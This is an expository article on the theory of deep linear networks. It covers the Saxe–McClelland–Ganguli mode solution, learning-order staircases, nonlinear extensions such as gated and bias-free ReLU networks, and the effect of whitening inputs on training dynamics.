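# Idealising Assumptions in Theories of Deep Linear Networks

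## Deep linear networks and the assumptions that make them solvable

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of adjustable weights, then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to each result. Two common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how the error changes with each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. This works very well in practice, but for most networks nobody can write down a formula for the path the weights will take.

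A deep linear network is what remains when one takes the activation functions out. It computes

f(x) = WL…W2W1x,

where x is a column of d0 numbers, each Wj is a matrix with dj rows and d(j−1) columns, and the depth L is at least 2. The numbers d1 to d(L−1) are the widths of the hidden layers. The product WL…W1, known as the end-to-end matrix, is itself just one matrix, so a deep linear network can compute nothing that a single layer could not. As a practical tool it is close to pointless. Its interest lies in its training, which behaves quite unlike the training of a single layer. Depth and nonlinearity normally arrive together, as Saxe, in *Précis of Deep linear neural networks*, points out, and the linear network separates them: whatever is odd about its training must come from the layering.

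Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare the role of deep linear networks in their field to that of the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge researchers to learn all they can from layered linear models before treating activation functions as the key feature. But removing the activation functions does not by itself make training solvable. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, still assume continuous time, inputs with a very special covariance, fresh data at every step and two conditions on the weights that they call standard. How much we can learn about ordinary networks from the linear theory depends on how each of these assumptions affects the results.

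### The equations of training

Each training sample pairs an input x with a desired output y. The squared loss is half the average of ‖y − Wx‖² over the samples, where W is the network's end-to-end matrix. Expanding the square shows that, apart from a constant, the loss depends on the data only through the input covariance Σxx, the average of xxᵀ, and the input–output correlation Σyx, the average of yxᵀ. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is WΣxx − Σyx. With a million samples of 100 inputs and 10 outputs, training therefore depends on the data only through a 100 × 100 matrix and a 10 × 100 matrix.

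That compression relies on the first two assumptions, linearity and squared loss. Linearity lets us take the weights outside the average over samples; with ReLU units, the sum would depend on which units are active for each sample. The squared loss makes the gradient linear in the prediction. Under most other losses, each sample's current prediction enters the gradient nonlinearly, so two summary matrices are no longer enough.

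For two weight matrices, the chain rule turns the gradient for W into gradients for W1 and W2. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W1 by η W2ᵀ(Σyx − W2W1Σxx). Now let the steps become infinitely small. The result is gradient flow, a pair of differential equations:

τ dW1/dt = W2ᵀ(Σyx − W2W1Σxx)

τ dW2/dt = (Σyx − W2W1Σxx)W1ᵀ

Here the time constant τ is one over the learning rate and t counts steps, so at a learning rate of 0.001 one τ is a thousand steps. These are the equations that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, managed to solve in a special case. (They count layers of units, not matrices, and so speak of a three-layer network. They also use sums over the data where the equations above use averages, which changes only the unit of time.)

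The two equations also assume that the network has no batch normalisation, which many practical networks use to rescale each hidden unit to zero mean and unit variance over the current batch of examples. The size of that rescaling depends on W1 and the data, so a network with batch normalisation does not compute a plain product of weight matrices, and the equations do not describe it.

The network's output is linear in its input but not in its weights, since doubling both weight matrices quadruples the output. The learning equations are therefore nonlinear. The right-hand side for W1, for example, contains the term W2ᵀW2W1Σxx, which is cubic in the weights. A single-layer model has no such term, and its equation, τ dW/dt = Σyx − WΣxx, is linear and has a textbook solution.

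The loss is also not convex in the weights, as Cohen and Razin (2024) prove in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*. When all the weights are zero, every gradient is zero, because each one contains the other matrices as factors. On a convex surface, any point with zero gradient is a global minimum, but the all-zero network is not one unless the zero map fits the data best. The smallest example is a two-layer network with one weight per layer, a and b, whose product should equal 1. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), gives a product of 0.

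### Modes

To solve the equations one needs coordinates that suit the task, and the singular value decomposition supplies them. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, here

Σyx = s1u1v1ᵀ + s2u2v2ᵀ + …,

where the vectors v are perpendicular directions in the input space, the vectors u are perpendicular directions in the output space, all of them have length one, and the numbers s are positive or zero. One pair (u, v) is a mode and its s is the mode's strength. A mode pairs a pattern of inputs with the pattern of outputs that goes with it, and its strength measures how much of the input–output relationship it accounts for.

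Saxe's thesis work illustrates this with a toy data set. Four items (canary, salmon, oak and rose) each have their own input unit, and the network must predict seven properties. All four items grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, leaves and petals, respectively). The table of items and properties has four modes. The strongest weights all items equally and captures what they share, the next separates animals from plants, and the last two separate canary from salmon and oak from rose. Their singular values are in the ratio 2.65 to 1.73 to 1 to 1, so broader distinctions have stronger modes.

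### The decoupled solution

If the matrices V and U have the vectors v and u as their columns, and the matrix S has the strengths on its diagonal, then Σyx = USVᵀ. Saxe and colleagues make two assumptions.

The inputs are white, meaning that Σxx is the identity matrix. And the starting weights line up with the modes: W1 = RAVᵀ and W2 = UBRᵀ, where A and B are diagonal and R is any matrix with perpendicular columns of length one. In words, the first layer sends each input pattern v to a hidden direction of its own, and the second layer sends that hidden direction to the matching output pattern u. Substitute this into the equation for W1 and almost everything cancels:

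τ dW1/dt = R B(S − BA) Vᵀ.

The matrix in the middle is diagonal. Training therefore changes only the diagonal entries of A, the same happens to B, and weights that start out aligned stay aligned for good. Each mode has one number a from the first layer and one number b from the second, and they obey

da/dt = b(s − ab)/τ,  db/dt = a(s − ab)/τ,

with no reference to any other mode. A large matrix problem has fallen apart into many copies of a problem with two unknowns.

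The cancellation depends on both assumptions. If Σxx is not the identity, it remains on the right of the product and mixes the modes, unless the vectors v are its principal directions. If the starting weights are not aligned, A and B have off-diagonal entries and the growth of each mode depends on the others. Alignment is a demanding condition because the weights must be chosen with knowledge of the answer. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes that standard random initialisation does not satisfy it but all-zero weights trivially do, which makes very small random weights a plausible approximation. Fukumizu's exact solution from 1998 instead assumes balanced initial weights, for which W2ᵀW2 = W1W1ᵀ, but random weights do not satisfy that condition exactly either.

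The hidden width, d1, sets the length of R's columns. A space of d1 dimensions has at most d1 mutually perpendicular directions, so at most d1 modes can grow. A bottleneck, meaning a hidden layer narrower than both input and output, may therefore leave some modes out. Saxe and colleagues explain that the only stable end point in that case keeps the d1 strongest modes. Every other selection is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction. The equations for the modes that do grow are the same at any width.

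Multiplying the equation for a by a and the equation for b by b makes their right-hand sides equal, so a² and b² grow at the same rate and a² − b² stays constant throughout training. In the (a, b) plane, every training run therefore follows a hyperbola until it reaches the curve ab = s, where the mode is fully learned.

The last simplification sets a = b at the start, which by the conservation law keeps them equal for ever. The end-to-end strength of the mode, u = ab, then satisfies du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ. This is the logistic equation of population growth, with the solution

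u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u0 − 1)e^(−2st/τ)),

where u0 is the starting value. The curve is S-shaped. At first u grows exponentially but from almost nothing, so the loss hardly moves; then it shoots up; then it levels off at s. A single-layer model that starts at zero follows s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) instead, which rises fastest at the very beginning.

The table compares how long two modes, of strengths s = 2 and s = 1, take to reach half their strength when both start at u0 = 10⁻⁶. With two weight matrices, this time is (τ/2s) ln(s/u0 − 1). The table also includes a network with three weight matrices, for which du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(s − u)/τ when all three layers start equal.

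| Model | Strength 2 reaches half | Strength 1 reaches half |
|---|---|---|
| Single layer, starting at zero | 0.69τ | 0.69τ |
| Two weight matrices, u0 = 10⁻⁶ | 3.6τ | 6.9τ |
| Three weight matrices, u0 = 10⁻⁶ | about 50τ | about 99τ |

The single layer learns both modes at the same pace. With two matrices, the network learns the stronger mode first, with little overlap. At 3.6τ, the strong mode is halfway to its final value, while the weak one has reached only 0.14 per cent of its own. A mode takes about 2.2τ/s to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its final value regardless of where it started, but a smaller starting value delays the rise. If the starting weights are small enough, the learning curve looks like a staircase.

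The staircase can make a linear network's prediction move away from the correct value before returning to it. In the four-item example, the correct value for the prediction that a salmon can fly is zero. In the fully trained network, the first mode contributes ¼ to this prediction (a quarter of all items fly), the animal–plant mode another ¼, and the canary–salmon mode −½. The network learns the modes in that order, so the prediction climbs to ¼, then towards ½, and only later returns to zero. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) compares this with young children who believe for a while that worms have bones. In a single layer that starts from zero, the three contributions grow in fixed proportion, so they always cancel.

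### Lazy and rich training

The results so far assume a small start with a = b. The conservation law shows what happens from a very different start. From the two equations for a and b, the product ab grows at the rate (a² + b²)(s − ab)/τ. Suppose that a starts at 10 and b at 0. Then a² + b² stays at about 100, and the product approaches s exponentially, reaching half of s after 0.007τ for both strength 1 and strength 2, so the staircase disappears. Over the course of learning, a moves from 10 to 10.0005 in the mode of strength 1, and b moves from 0 to 0.1.

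This is a simple case of a distinction found throughout the theory of neural networks, between lazy and rich training. In lazy training, the hidden representations, here the vectors W1x, barely change. Small adjustments to the weights add up to a large change in the output, and the network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. The neural tangent kernel, which is the inner product of the network's weight-gradients at two inputs, then stays at its initial value and determines how training proceeds. In rich training, the hidden representations change substantially. Training from u = 10⁻⁶ is rich because, in the mode of strength 1, a and b each grow from 0.001 to 1. Both regimes also occur in ordinary nonlinear networks.

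### Infinite width and infinite data

The derivation above holds for any number of samples and hidden units, except that exactly white inputs require at least as many samples as input dimensions, because n samples cannot give a Σxx of rank higher than n. Other results about linear networks also assume a limit.

Letting the hidden widths go to infinity replaces the individual units with a population whose averages are no longer random. This limit is not unique, because, as Simon and colleagues explain, how the weights shrink as the width grows determines whether the infinite network trains lazily or richly.

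As the number of samples goes to infinity, Σxx and Σyx approach their population values. Training error then equals error on new data, so the theory cannot describe overfitting. Corlouer and colleagues work in this limit by drawing a fresh batch from the population at every step. The 2013 solution instead describes how a network fits its training sample, and does not by itself predict how well that fit generalises to new data.

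### Three ways of needing an assumption

A theorem's main conclusion can still hold when one of its assumptions fails. The assumption may be necessary for the conclusion to be true, for the specific formula, or only to keep the theorem short.

Some results are false without the assumption of infinitely small training steps. For a fixed learning rate, the continuous-time equations in the 2013 paper imply that the number of steps needed to learn a mode tends to zero as layers are added. Saxe and colleagues point out that this depends on infinitely small steps. Real training takes finite steps, and they estimate that the best learning rate falls roughly as one over the depth. With that included, the learning time approaches a finite value rather than going to zero. They confirmed this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with networks of up to 100 layers.

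The order in which modes appear also depends on the assumption of plain gradient descent. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) derives different dynamics for spectral gradient descent, an idealised form of the Muon training method that sets all nonzero singular values of each gradient matrix to one before taking the step. In the two-unknown equations, a and b then both grow from near zero at the constant rate 1/τ, whatever the mode's strength s, until ab reaches s. The mode of strength 1 is complete at 1τ and the mode of strength 2 at 1.4τ, so the weaker one now finishes first.

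In other cases, relaxing an assumption removes only the closed-form solution, the explicit formula for the weights or the output at every moment of training. The logistic formula is no longer exact without aligned starting weights, but it still approximated the learning curves reasonably well when Saxe and colleagues simulated a linear network from small random weights, on 32 perpendicular inputs with 1,000 output features each. Corlouer and colleagues trained small networks with noisy gradients from random weights that were neither aligned nor balanced, and the modes still appeared in order of strength. Non-white inputs also remove the closed form in general, according to *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026). Losing a formula is not evidence for or against the conclusion people drew from it, so the conclusion needs a separate check, by simulation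 or by proving a weaker statement.

Some assumptions, such as a = b, only shorten the algebra. When a and b differ, the 2013 paper gives an exact expression for the learning time in terms of hyperbolic functions, and for small starting weights the time still scales as τ/s. Cohen and Razin similarly assume square weight matrices in one of their main proofs, but remark that a slightly more involved derivation avoids this assumption.

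An assumption that matters to one result can be unnecessary for another. The formula for the S-shaped curve depends on the squared loss. The same derivation also shows that a² − b² is conserved, but this result requires hardly any of the derivation's assumptions. Cohen and Razin prove a matrix version, that W(j+1)ᵀW(j+1) − WjWjᵀ stays constant during training, for every pair of adjacent layers and a very broad class of losses. Their proof relies on gradient flow and the fact that the network is a product of matrices, but not on white inputs or aligned weights.

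## Removing the activation functions

The layers of a deep linear network collapse into one matrix, so the network can add up the separate effects of its inputs but cannot represent a relationship in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. The smallest example is the product y = x1x2, where each input is 1 or −1 and the four combinations are equally common. This is the standard exclusive-or (XOR) task, in which the output depends on whether the two inputs agree.

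| x1 | x2 | y = x1x2 | y·x1 | y·x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two entries of Σyx, the averages of y·x1 and y·x2, are both zero, so every mode has strength zero even though the inputs are exactly white. With equal layers, the mode equation becomes du/dt = −2u²/τ, so u can only shrink from its starting value of 10⁻⁶, and it takes 500,000τ to halve. The loss stays at ½, the same as for a network that always outputs zero.

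For a linear network that prediction is correct, because zero is the best linear fit to these four points. But the theory would predict the same path for every weight if all four targets were 0, since Σxx and Σyx would be the same.

A ReLU network needs only four hidden units to compute the product on these inputs:

x1x2 = ½[ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(−x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1)].

With ReLUs, gradient descent also has a nonzero gradient from the first step. While the network's output is still close to zero, the output weight of a hidden unit with input weights w1 and w2 changes at a rate proportional to the average of y·ReLU(w1x1 + w2x2). This average is half the smaller of |w1| and |w2|, positive if the two weights have the same sign and negative if they do not. For a linear unit, the corresponding average is always zero. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*,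 trained ReLU networks with 128 hidden units on a family of tasks built around this one, and the networks learned the product from very small random initial weights.

### What a linear network keeps

Removing the activation functions leaves much of what makes deep networks awkward to train, including the non-convex loss, the saddle points, and the plateaus followed by sudden drops in the loss. Simon and colleagues add that gradient descent on linear networks still oscillates when its steps are nearly too large, and that the final solution still depends strongly on the starting weights. They also say that smaller starting weights, more layers, noisier gradients and an explicit penalty on large weights strengthen the tendency to learn one mode at a time.

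Nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions before more complicated ones, and Simon and colleagues think the linear staircase closely mirrors this. The resemblance is suggestive, but the order is more precisely defined in the linear case, where the strength s of each mode determines it in advance. The product task has no mode of positive strength, so it has no place in the linear theory's order.

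### A tanh network against the linear formula

Saxe and colleagues tested their S-shaped formula on a nonlinear network in the 2013 paper. They reused the data from their linear simulation, which had 32 perpendicular inputs with 1,000 output features each. A random process with a flip probability of 0.1 generated the features on a five-level binary tree, so items on neighbouring branches had similar features. The network had 32 hidden units with tanh activation, a learning rate of 0.0005 and small random starting weights.

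A tanh network has no end-to-end matrix, so its mode strengths need a new definition. Saxe and colleagues computed the correlation matrix between the inputs and the network's own outputs, and measured how much of each mode of Σyx it contained during training. The linear formula approximated the resulting curves reasonably well.

For each of 100 random starts, they also measured how much later than the formula's time each simulated mode reached half strength, as a fraction of the formula's time. They report these delays only in a graph and attribute them to competition between modes and the flattening of tanh. Competition also slows a linear network whose starting weights are not aligned. Tanh falls short of the straight line by 0.3 per cent for a hidden input of 0.1 and by 24 per cent for an input of 1, so a network with small weights is almost linear at first and becomes less so as it learns.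 Saxe and colleagues therefore expect their solutions to describe such networks well early in learning, but not once the networks enter the nonlinear regime.

I would not read too much into the agreement, one is tempted to add, because perpendicular inputs make this an easy case.

A linear map can fit any targets on 32 perpendicular inputs, so the task did not need an activation function. The experiment shows that tanh units need not change the timing much when a linear solution exists. Saxe and colleagues warn that the similarity is "likely to be problem dependent".

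### Bad local minima from a slight nonlinearity

At least one theorem about deep linear networks does not carry over to networks with almost linear units. With squared loss, every local minimum of a deep linear network is a global minimum. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, prove that this property fails for nearly any data set when the units are even slightly nonlinear.

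Their main theorem concerns networks with biases (adjustable constants added to each unit's input and to the output), one hidden layer of at least two units, and a single output. The activation function has slope s₊ for positive inputs and a different slope s₋ for negative ones. ReLU has slopes 1 and 0, but the theorem also covers slopes of 1.000001 and 1. If the data points are distinct and no linear model with an intercept fits them perfectly, the network has infinitely many bad local minima, each with the same loss as the best linear fit.

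The proof starts by making the biases of the hidden units so large that every unit receives a positive input from every sample. The network is then linear on the training data, and one can choose its weights to give the least-squares fit. A small enough change to the weights leaves all those inputs positive, so the network stays linear on the data and cannot improve on least squares, which makes the point a local minimum. Multiplying a layer's weights and biases by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's weights by the same constant gives another local minimum, so there are infinitely many.

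Yun and colleagues then find a better point elsewhere. They sort the samples by their least-squares predictions and cut the list in two. A pair of hidden units facing in opposite directions can then push all predictions below the cut one way and all those above it the other way. The size of the push is proportional to (s₊ − s₋)/(s₊ + s₋), so it vanishes only if the slopes are equal. Unless the errors on each side of the cut sum to zero, a small push in the right direction lowers the loss. A separate argument covers data sets with no suitable cut. In the product task, the bad minimum is a ReLU network that outputs 0 for all four inputs, although four units could fit them perfectly.

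For smooth activation functions, including tanh and the sigmoid, Yun and colleagues give a single counterexample. It has three samples and two hidden units, and the loss, summed over the samples, is ⅓ at the bad local minimum and zero at the global minimum. This is much weaker than a result for nearly all data sets, but it rules out a general theorem for these functions.

The theorem of Yun and colleagues describes the loss surface, not the path gradient descent takes across it, so it leaves open whether training reaches these bad minima. If the inputs average to zero and the biases start at zero, no hidden unit can begin with a positive input on every sample, so training does not start in the region their proof uses. Yun and colleagues also cite a result by Venturi and colleagues that, with at least as many hidden units as samples, none of the bad minima is strict, meaning that each has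 neighbouring points with the same loss.

In some settings, however, gradient descent does get stuck at a linear solution. *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Like Linear Networks?* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2024) discusses results of this kind by Holzmüller and Steinwart and by Boursier and Flammarion. Nobody has shown that this usually happens.

### Gated linear networks

Theorists have solved several nonlinear models, each under its own assumptions about the data, but as of April 2026 Simon and colleagues saw no framework that unified them. Some of these models stay as close as possible to the linear theory.

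Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen introduced gated deep linear networks in 2022. Such a network consists of several linear pathways from input to output, with gates that switch units or connections on or off for each sample. The network is linear for each sample, but different samples can use different pathways, so the network as a whole can compute a nonlinear function. Each pathway has its own Σxx and Σyx, which include only the samples for which its gates are open. When two pathways are open for the same sample, both learn from the same remaining error, so the one that learns faster leaves less error for the other to correct.

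In the product task, for example, each of the four inputs can be given its own pathway. The pathway for (1, 1) has Σyx = (¼, ¼), which is no longer zero and has a mode of strength √2/4, or about 0.35. The pathway's input covariance in that direction is ½, so its strength u again follows a logistic equation, du/dt = 2u(0.35 − 0.5u)/τ. Starting from u = 10⁻⁶, the pathway is half-learned after about 19τ and ends at u = 0.71, which gives the correct output of 1.

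Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen treat the gates as part of the data set, so their theory explains how the pathways learn but not how a network acquires its gates. The full reduction to separate modes also requires that the pathways' correlation matrices share their singular vectors and that the weights align with those vectors. Jarvis and colleagues point out that one can still derive a reduced equation without the shared vectors, but it contains an additional matrix multiplication.

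Jarvis and colleagues use gates to describe ordinary ReLU networks. A ReLU unit acts as a gate, multiplying its input by 1 if the input is positive and by 0 if not. One can therefore copy any ReLU network exactly by recording when each unit is on and setting the gates to match. This explains nothing, because it requires training the ReLU network first. Jarvis and colleagues instead aim to find a few fixed gating patterns that reproduce the whole course of training.

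This was tested on the product task with a third input, equal to Δ when y = 1 and −Δ when y = −1. For any Δ above zero, a linear network can solve the task using the third input alone. Two gating patterns seem natural. A network can have one pathway for the positive samples and one for the negative, in which case the first two inputs cancel and each pathway has strength Δ/2. Or it can have one pathway for each sample, each with strength √(2 + Δ²)/4. From small starting weights, the stronger pathways grow faster. The two strengths are equal when Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82.

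In the simulations, the ReLU network followed whichever gated network learned faster, and its whole loss curve closely matched the calculated one. At Δ = 0.5, it therefore learns a nonlinear boundary even though a linear one would do. The two solutions can give different outputs on new inputs. Given (1, 1, −0.5), which contradicts the pattern in the training data, the linear solution outputs −1 and the solution with four pathways outputs about 0.56.

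Jarvis and colleagues also applied the method to a larger task, in which a network must list an object's properties in one of three contexts. Four pathways reproduced the training of the ReLU network. The pathways that handled context were each active in two of the three contexts, so the network reused units instead of building a separate module for each context. These examples are strong tests of the equations, but a weaker test of whether the method can predict new cases, because it still depends on proposing the right gates. The gates in these examples also stay fixed throughout training, whereas the samples that activate a ReLU unit can change as its weights change.

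### ReLU networks without biases

Many theoretical papers on ReLU networks leave out the biases to simplify the algebra. Zhang and colleagues show that, with two weight matrices, this can remove much of the nonlinearity as well. Their argument begins with the identity

ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|.

The network's output is a weighted sum of such terms, so it is a linear function plus an even function (one that gives the same value at x and −x). The only odd functions the network can represent, those for which f(−x) = −f(x), are therefore linear.

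A ReLU network can train like a linear one, but more slowly, when the data are symmetric. Suppose that −x occurs in the data as often as x, and that the target is odd. A ReLU unit is active on one side of a plane through the origin, so it learns from only half of the samples. But Σxx and Σyx are the same for every such half as for the whole data set, so each unit learns from the same statistics as a linear unit would. The network therefore follows the linear equations at half speed, with weights √2 times larger. For a leaky ReLU, which has slope α for negative inputs, the speed is (1 + α)/2 times that of the linear network. If the inputs are also white, there is a closed-form solution.

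To prove this for the whole of training, Zhang and colleagues assume that the first weight matrix starts with rank one and matches the second, and that the positive and negative output weights have equal total size. In a wide network, small random weights come close to meeting these conditions after the early phase of training. In simulations that started from such weights, the rescaled weights stayed within 0.3 per cent of the linear network's. The theorem holds for both squared and logistic loss.

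The product task has symmetric inputs but an even target, so it falls outside the theorem. The |z| part of the activation function is what makes it learnable. (A tanh network without biases has the opposite problem: it can represent only odd functions, so it cannot compute the product at all.)

An earlier proof by Lyu and colleagues makes the data symmetric by adding the sample (−x, −y) for every (x, y). Zhang and colleagues note that this can make a network fail on a nonlinear task it might have learned from the original data. Such symmetry also means that some published results about ReLU networks without biases are really results about linear networks.

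The equivalence does not extend to deeper networks. With three weight matrices, a ReLU network without biases can represent some odd nonlinear functions. In experiments with a linear target and symmetric inputs, deep ReLU networks still developed simple weights, but their middle matrices had rank two, whereas those of a linear network have rank one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest adding biases as one way to reach properly nonlinear behaviour. However, *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* reports experiments in which ReLU networks with biases followed linear models more closely. On nonlinear problems, these networks behaved much like linear models early in training and then diverged from them. The same early phase can appear in image classification. The two findings are compatible because the theorem covers the whole of training on symmetric data, while the experiments show a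 temporary resemblance on other data. Still, they make it hard to say in general whether biases bring a ReLU network closer to the linear theory or move it further away.

### Nearly linear networks

A more direct approach is to treat the nonlinearity as a small disturbance. *A Generalization Bound for Nearly-Linear Networks* (Golikov, 2024) studies leaky ReLU networks whose slope for negative inputs is 1 − ε, so ε = 0 gives a linear network and ε = 1 an ordinary ReLU network. The aim is a generalisation bound, which is a guaranteed upper limit on the error rate on new data.

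The classical way to obtain a generalisation bound is to count parameters, but large networks have too many for this to work. Golikov instead trains a linear network from the same starting weights and puts its final weights into the nonlinear network. This proxy differs from the nonlinear network trained directly by an amount proportional to ε, and adding a linear correction reduces the difference to order ε². Given the starting weights, the trained linear network depends on the data only through d0 numbers, where d0 is the input dimension. The proxy therefore has d0 effective parameters, or twice that with the correction, at any width or depth. With 49 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, that means 49 or 98 parameters instead of 50,000 weights. The bound for the original network combines its training error, the parameter-counting bound for the proxy and the difference between the two networks.

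This is compatible with the bad local minima that Yun and colleagues found. An arbitrarily small ε is enough to create such minima, but over a fixed training time the trained network stays close to the linear one. So a theorem about the whole loss surface can fail as soon as ε is nonzero, even though a prediction about the path of training loses accuracy only gradually as ε grows.

The derivation keeps the linear theory's assumptions of whitened inputs, squared loss and gradient flow, needs at least as many samples as input dimensions, and adds the assumption that ε is small. Golikov tested the bound on a two-layer network with MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. The bound, which can be calculated before training, was meaningful only for negative slopes of at least 0.99. Even if every term were as tight as the method allows, the slope would have to be at least 0.6, whereas ReLU's is 0. The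 bound also grows without limit as training continues, and in that best case it is informative only early on, before the network begins to use its nonlinearity.

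## Whitened inputs

In the 2013 solution, the modes separate only if the input covariance Σxx is the identity matrix. Few real data sets have this property. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, for example, so a few directions in the input space carry most of the variance. The usual remedy is to whiten the data before training, which means replacing each input x with

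x̃ = Σxx^(−1/2)x,

where Σxx^(−1/2) is the inverse of the symmetric square root of Σxx. Along each eigenvector of Σxx, this divides the input by the square root of its variance in that direction. (Variance here means the average square, which is the ordinary variance when the inputs average to zero.) The new covariance is Σxx^(−1/2)ΣxxΣxx^(−1/2), which is the identity. White inputs stay white under any rotation, so other ways to whiten exist; this one, ZCA whitening, adds no rotation.

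### The loss, the best fit and the path

Let W be the end-to-end matrix of a network that receives whitened inputs, and let Φ = ΣyxΣxx^(−1/2) be the correlation of those inputs with the outputs. Expanding the squared loss gives

½ average of ‖y − Wx̃‖² = ½ average of ‖y‖² − tr(WᵀΦ) + ½‖W‖².

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, and tr(WᵀΦ) is the sum of the products of matching entries of W and Φ. Completing the square turns the right-hand side into

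½‖W − Φ‖² + constant,

where the constant is half the difference between the average of ‖y‖² and ‖Φ‖². Training now amounts to splitting one known matrix, Φ, into the factors W1 to WL. The gradient with respect to W is W − Φ, which contains no covariance matrix that could mix the modes. The modes are now those of Φ, which in general differ from those of Σyx.

In *Asymptotic convergence rate of Dropout on shallow linear neural networks*, Senen-Cerda and Sanders (2020) start from this form of the loss to study dropout, which switches off random units at each training step. They point out that whitening requires an invertible Σxx, which rules out data sets with fewer samples than input dimensions. Even a large data set fails the condition if one pixel is black in every image. Some theories whiten with the covariance of the whole population instead, which leaves a finite sample only approximately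 white.

Whitening does not change the best achievable fit. A network with end-to-end matrix W on the original inputs makes the same predictions as one with end-to-end matrix WΣxx^(1/2) on the whitened inputs. Multiplying by an invertible matrix preserves rank, so this holds even for networks with a bottleneck.

The path of gradient descent does change. To see how, take a two-layer network that trains on whitened inputs, and rewrite its first layer so that it accepts the original ones. Its equations become

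τ dW1/dt = W2ᵀ(Σyx − W2W1Σxx)Σxx^(−1)

τ dW2/dt = (Σyx − W2W1Σxx)W1ᵀ.

The second equation is the same as without whitening. The first has an extra factor, Σxx^(−1), which enlarges the steps along low-variance input directions and shrinks them along high-variance ones. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) point out in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* that in a single-layer model, the same factor turns gradient descent into Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss to choose each step.

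### Shared eigenvectors

Full whitening is more than the separation into modes needs. It is enough that the vectors v of the modes are also eigenvectors of Σxx, so that Σxx = VΛVᵀ, where Λ is diagonal and contains the input variance λ of each mode. With aligned starting weights, W1 = RAVᵀ and W2 = UBRᵀ, the equation for the first layer becomes

τ dW1/dt = R B(S − BAΛ) Vᵀ.

The matrix in brackets is still diagonal, so each mode still trains on its own. If its two layers start equal, its strength u follows

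du/dt = 2u(s − λu)/τ.

This is again a logistic equation. The strength now levels off at s/λ, which is the mode's true weight w, and reaches half of that after (τ/2s) ln(s/(λu0) − 1). *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) gives the explicit solution for two weight matrices. Saxe and colleagues show in the supplement to their work on semantic development that the modes separate at any depth. Autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input, meet the condition automatically because their Σyx equals Σxx.

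Two modes with different input variances show what whitening does to the order of learning. Both start from u = 10⁻⁶.

| | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|
| True weight w | 1 | 2 |
| Input variance λ | 4 | 1 |
| Strength s = λw | 4 | 2 |
| Reaches half of its final value | 1.7τ | 3.6τ |
| Strength after whitening, √λ·w | 2 | 2 |
| Reaches half after whitening | 3.6τ | 3.6τ |

Without whitening, the network learns A well before B. Whitening the inputs makes it learn both at exactly the same time, although the task and the best solution are unchanged.

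The squared whitened strength, λw², is the output variance that a mode accounts for, and it equals 4 for both modes here. A deep linear network trained on white inputs therefore learns first the modes that reduce the loss most. On other inputs it favours directions with high input variance, because s contains λ rather than √λ. Whitening can reverse the order in which modes are learned. If the true weights were 1 and 3, the half-times would be 1.7τ for A and 2.5τ for B without whitening, and 3.6τ for A and 2.5τ for B with it.

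This second example also limits a result of Gidel and colleagues, who state that as the starting weights shrink to zero, the network passes through the best rank-one solution, then the best rank-two solution, and so on. This is correct for white inputs and for autoencoders. But with unwhitened inputs and true weights of 1 and 3, the network first learns A, which accounts for an output variance of 4, although the best rank-one solution is B, which accounts for 9. Shared eigenvectors keep the modes separate, but they do not ensure that the network learns them in order of the output variance they account for.

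Saxe and colleagues illustrate the role of input variance with a network that must judge how much wider a rectangle is than it is tall. They scale the correct answer so that it always has variance 1. If the two side lengths are strongly correlated, most rectangles are nearly square and the difference between the sides varies little, so training takes longer. When each side has variance 1 and the mode starts from 10⁻⁶, the equation above gives a half-time of 6.9τ for uncorrelated sides and 81τ for a correlation of 0.99. After whitening, the half-time is 6.9τ in both cases. A theory that assumes white inputs cannot explain why training takes longer when the sides are correlated.

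### How close real data come

In a classification task, the number of classes limits how many eigenvectors must be shared. With ten classes, Σyx has at most ten modes, so at most ten directions in the input space need to be eigenvectors of Σxx. Gidel and colleagues measured how far three image collections depart from each assumption: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and the larger ImageNet, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Their scores for both assumptions run from 0, where the assumption holds exactly, to 1.

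| Data set | Departure from white inputs | Departure from shared eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.70 | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

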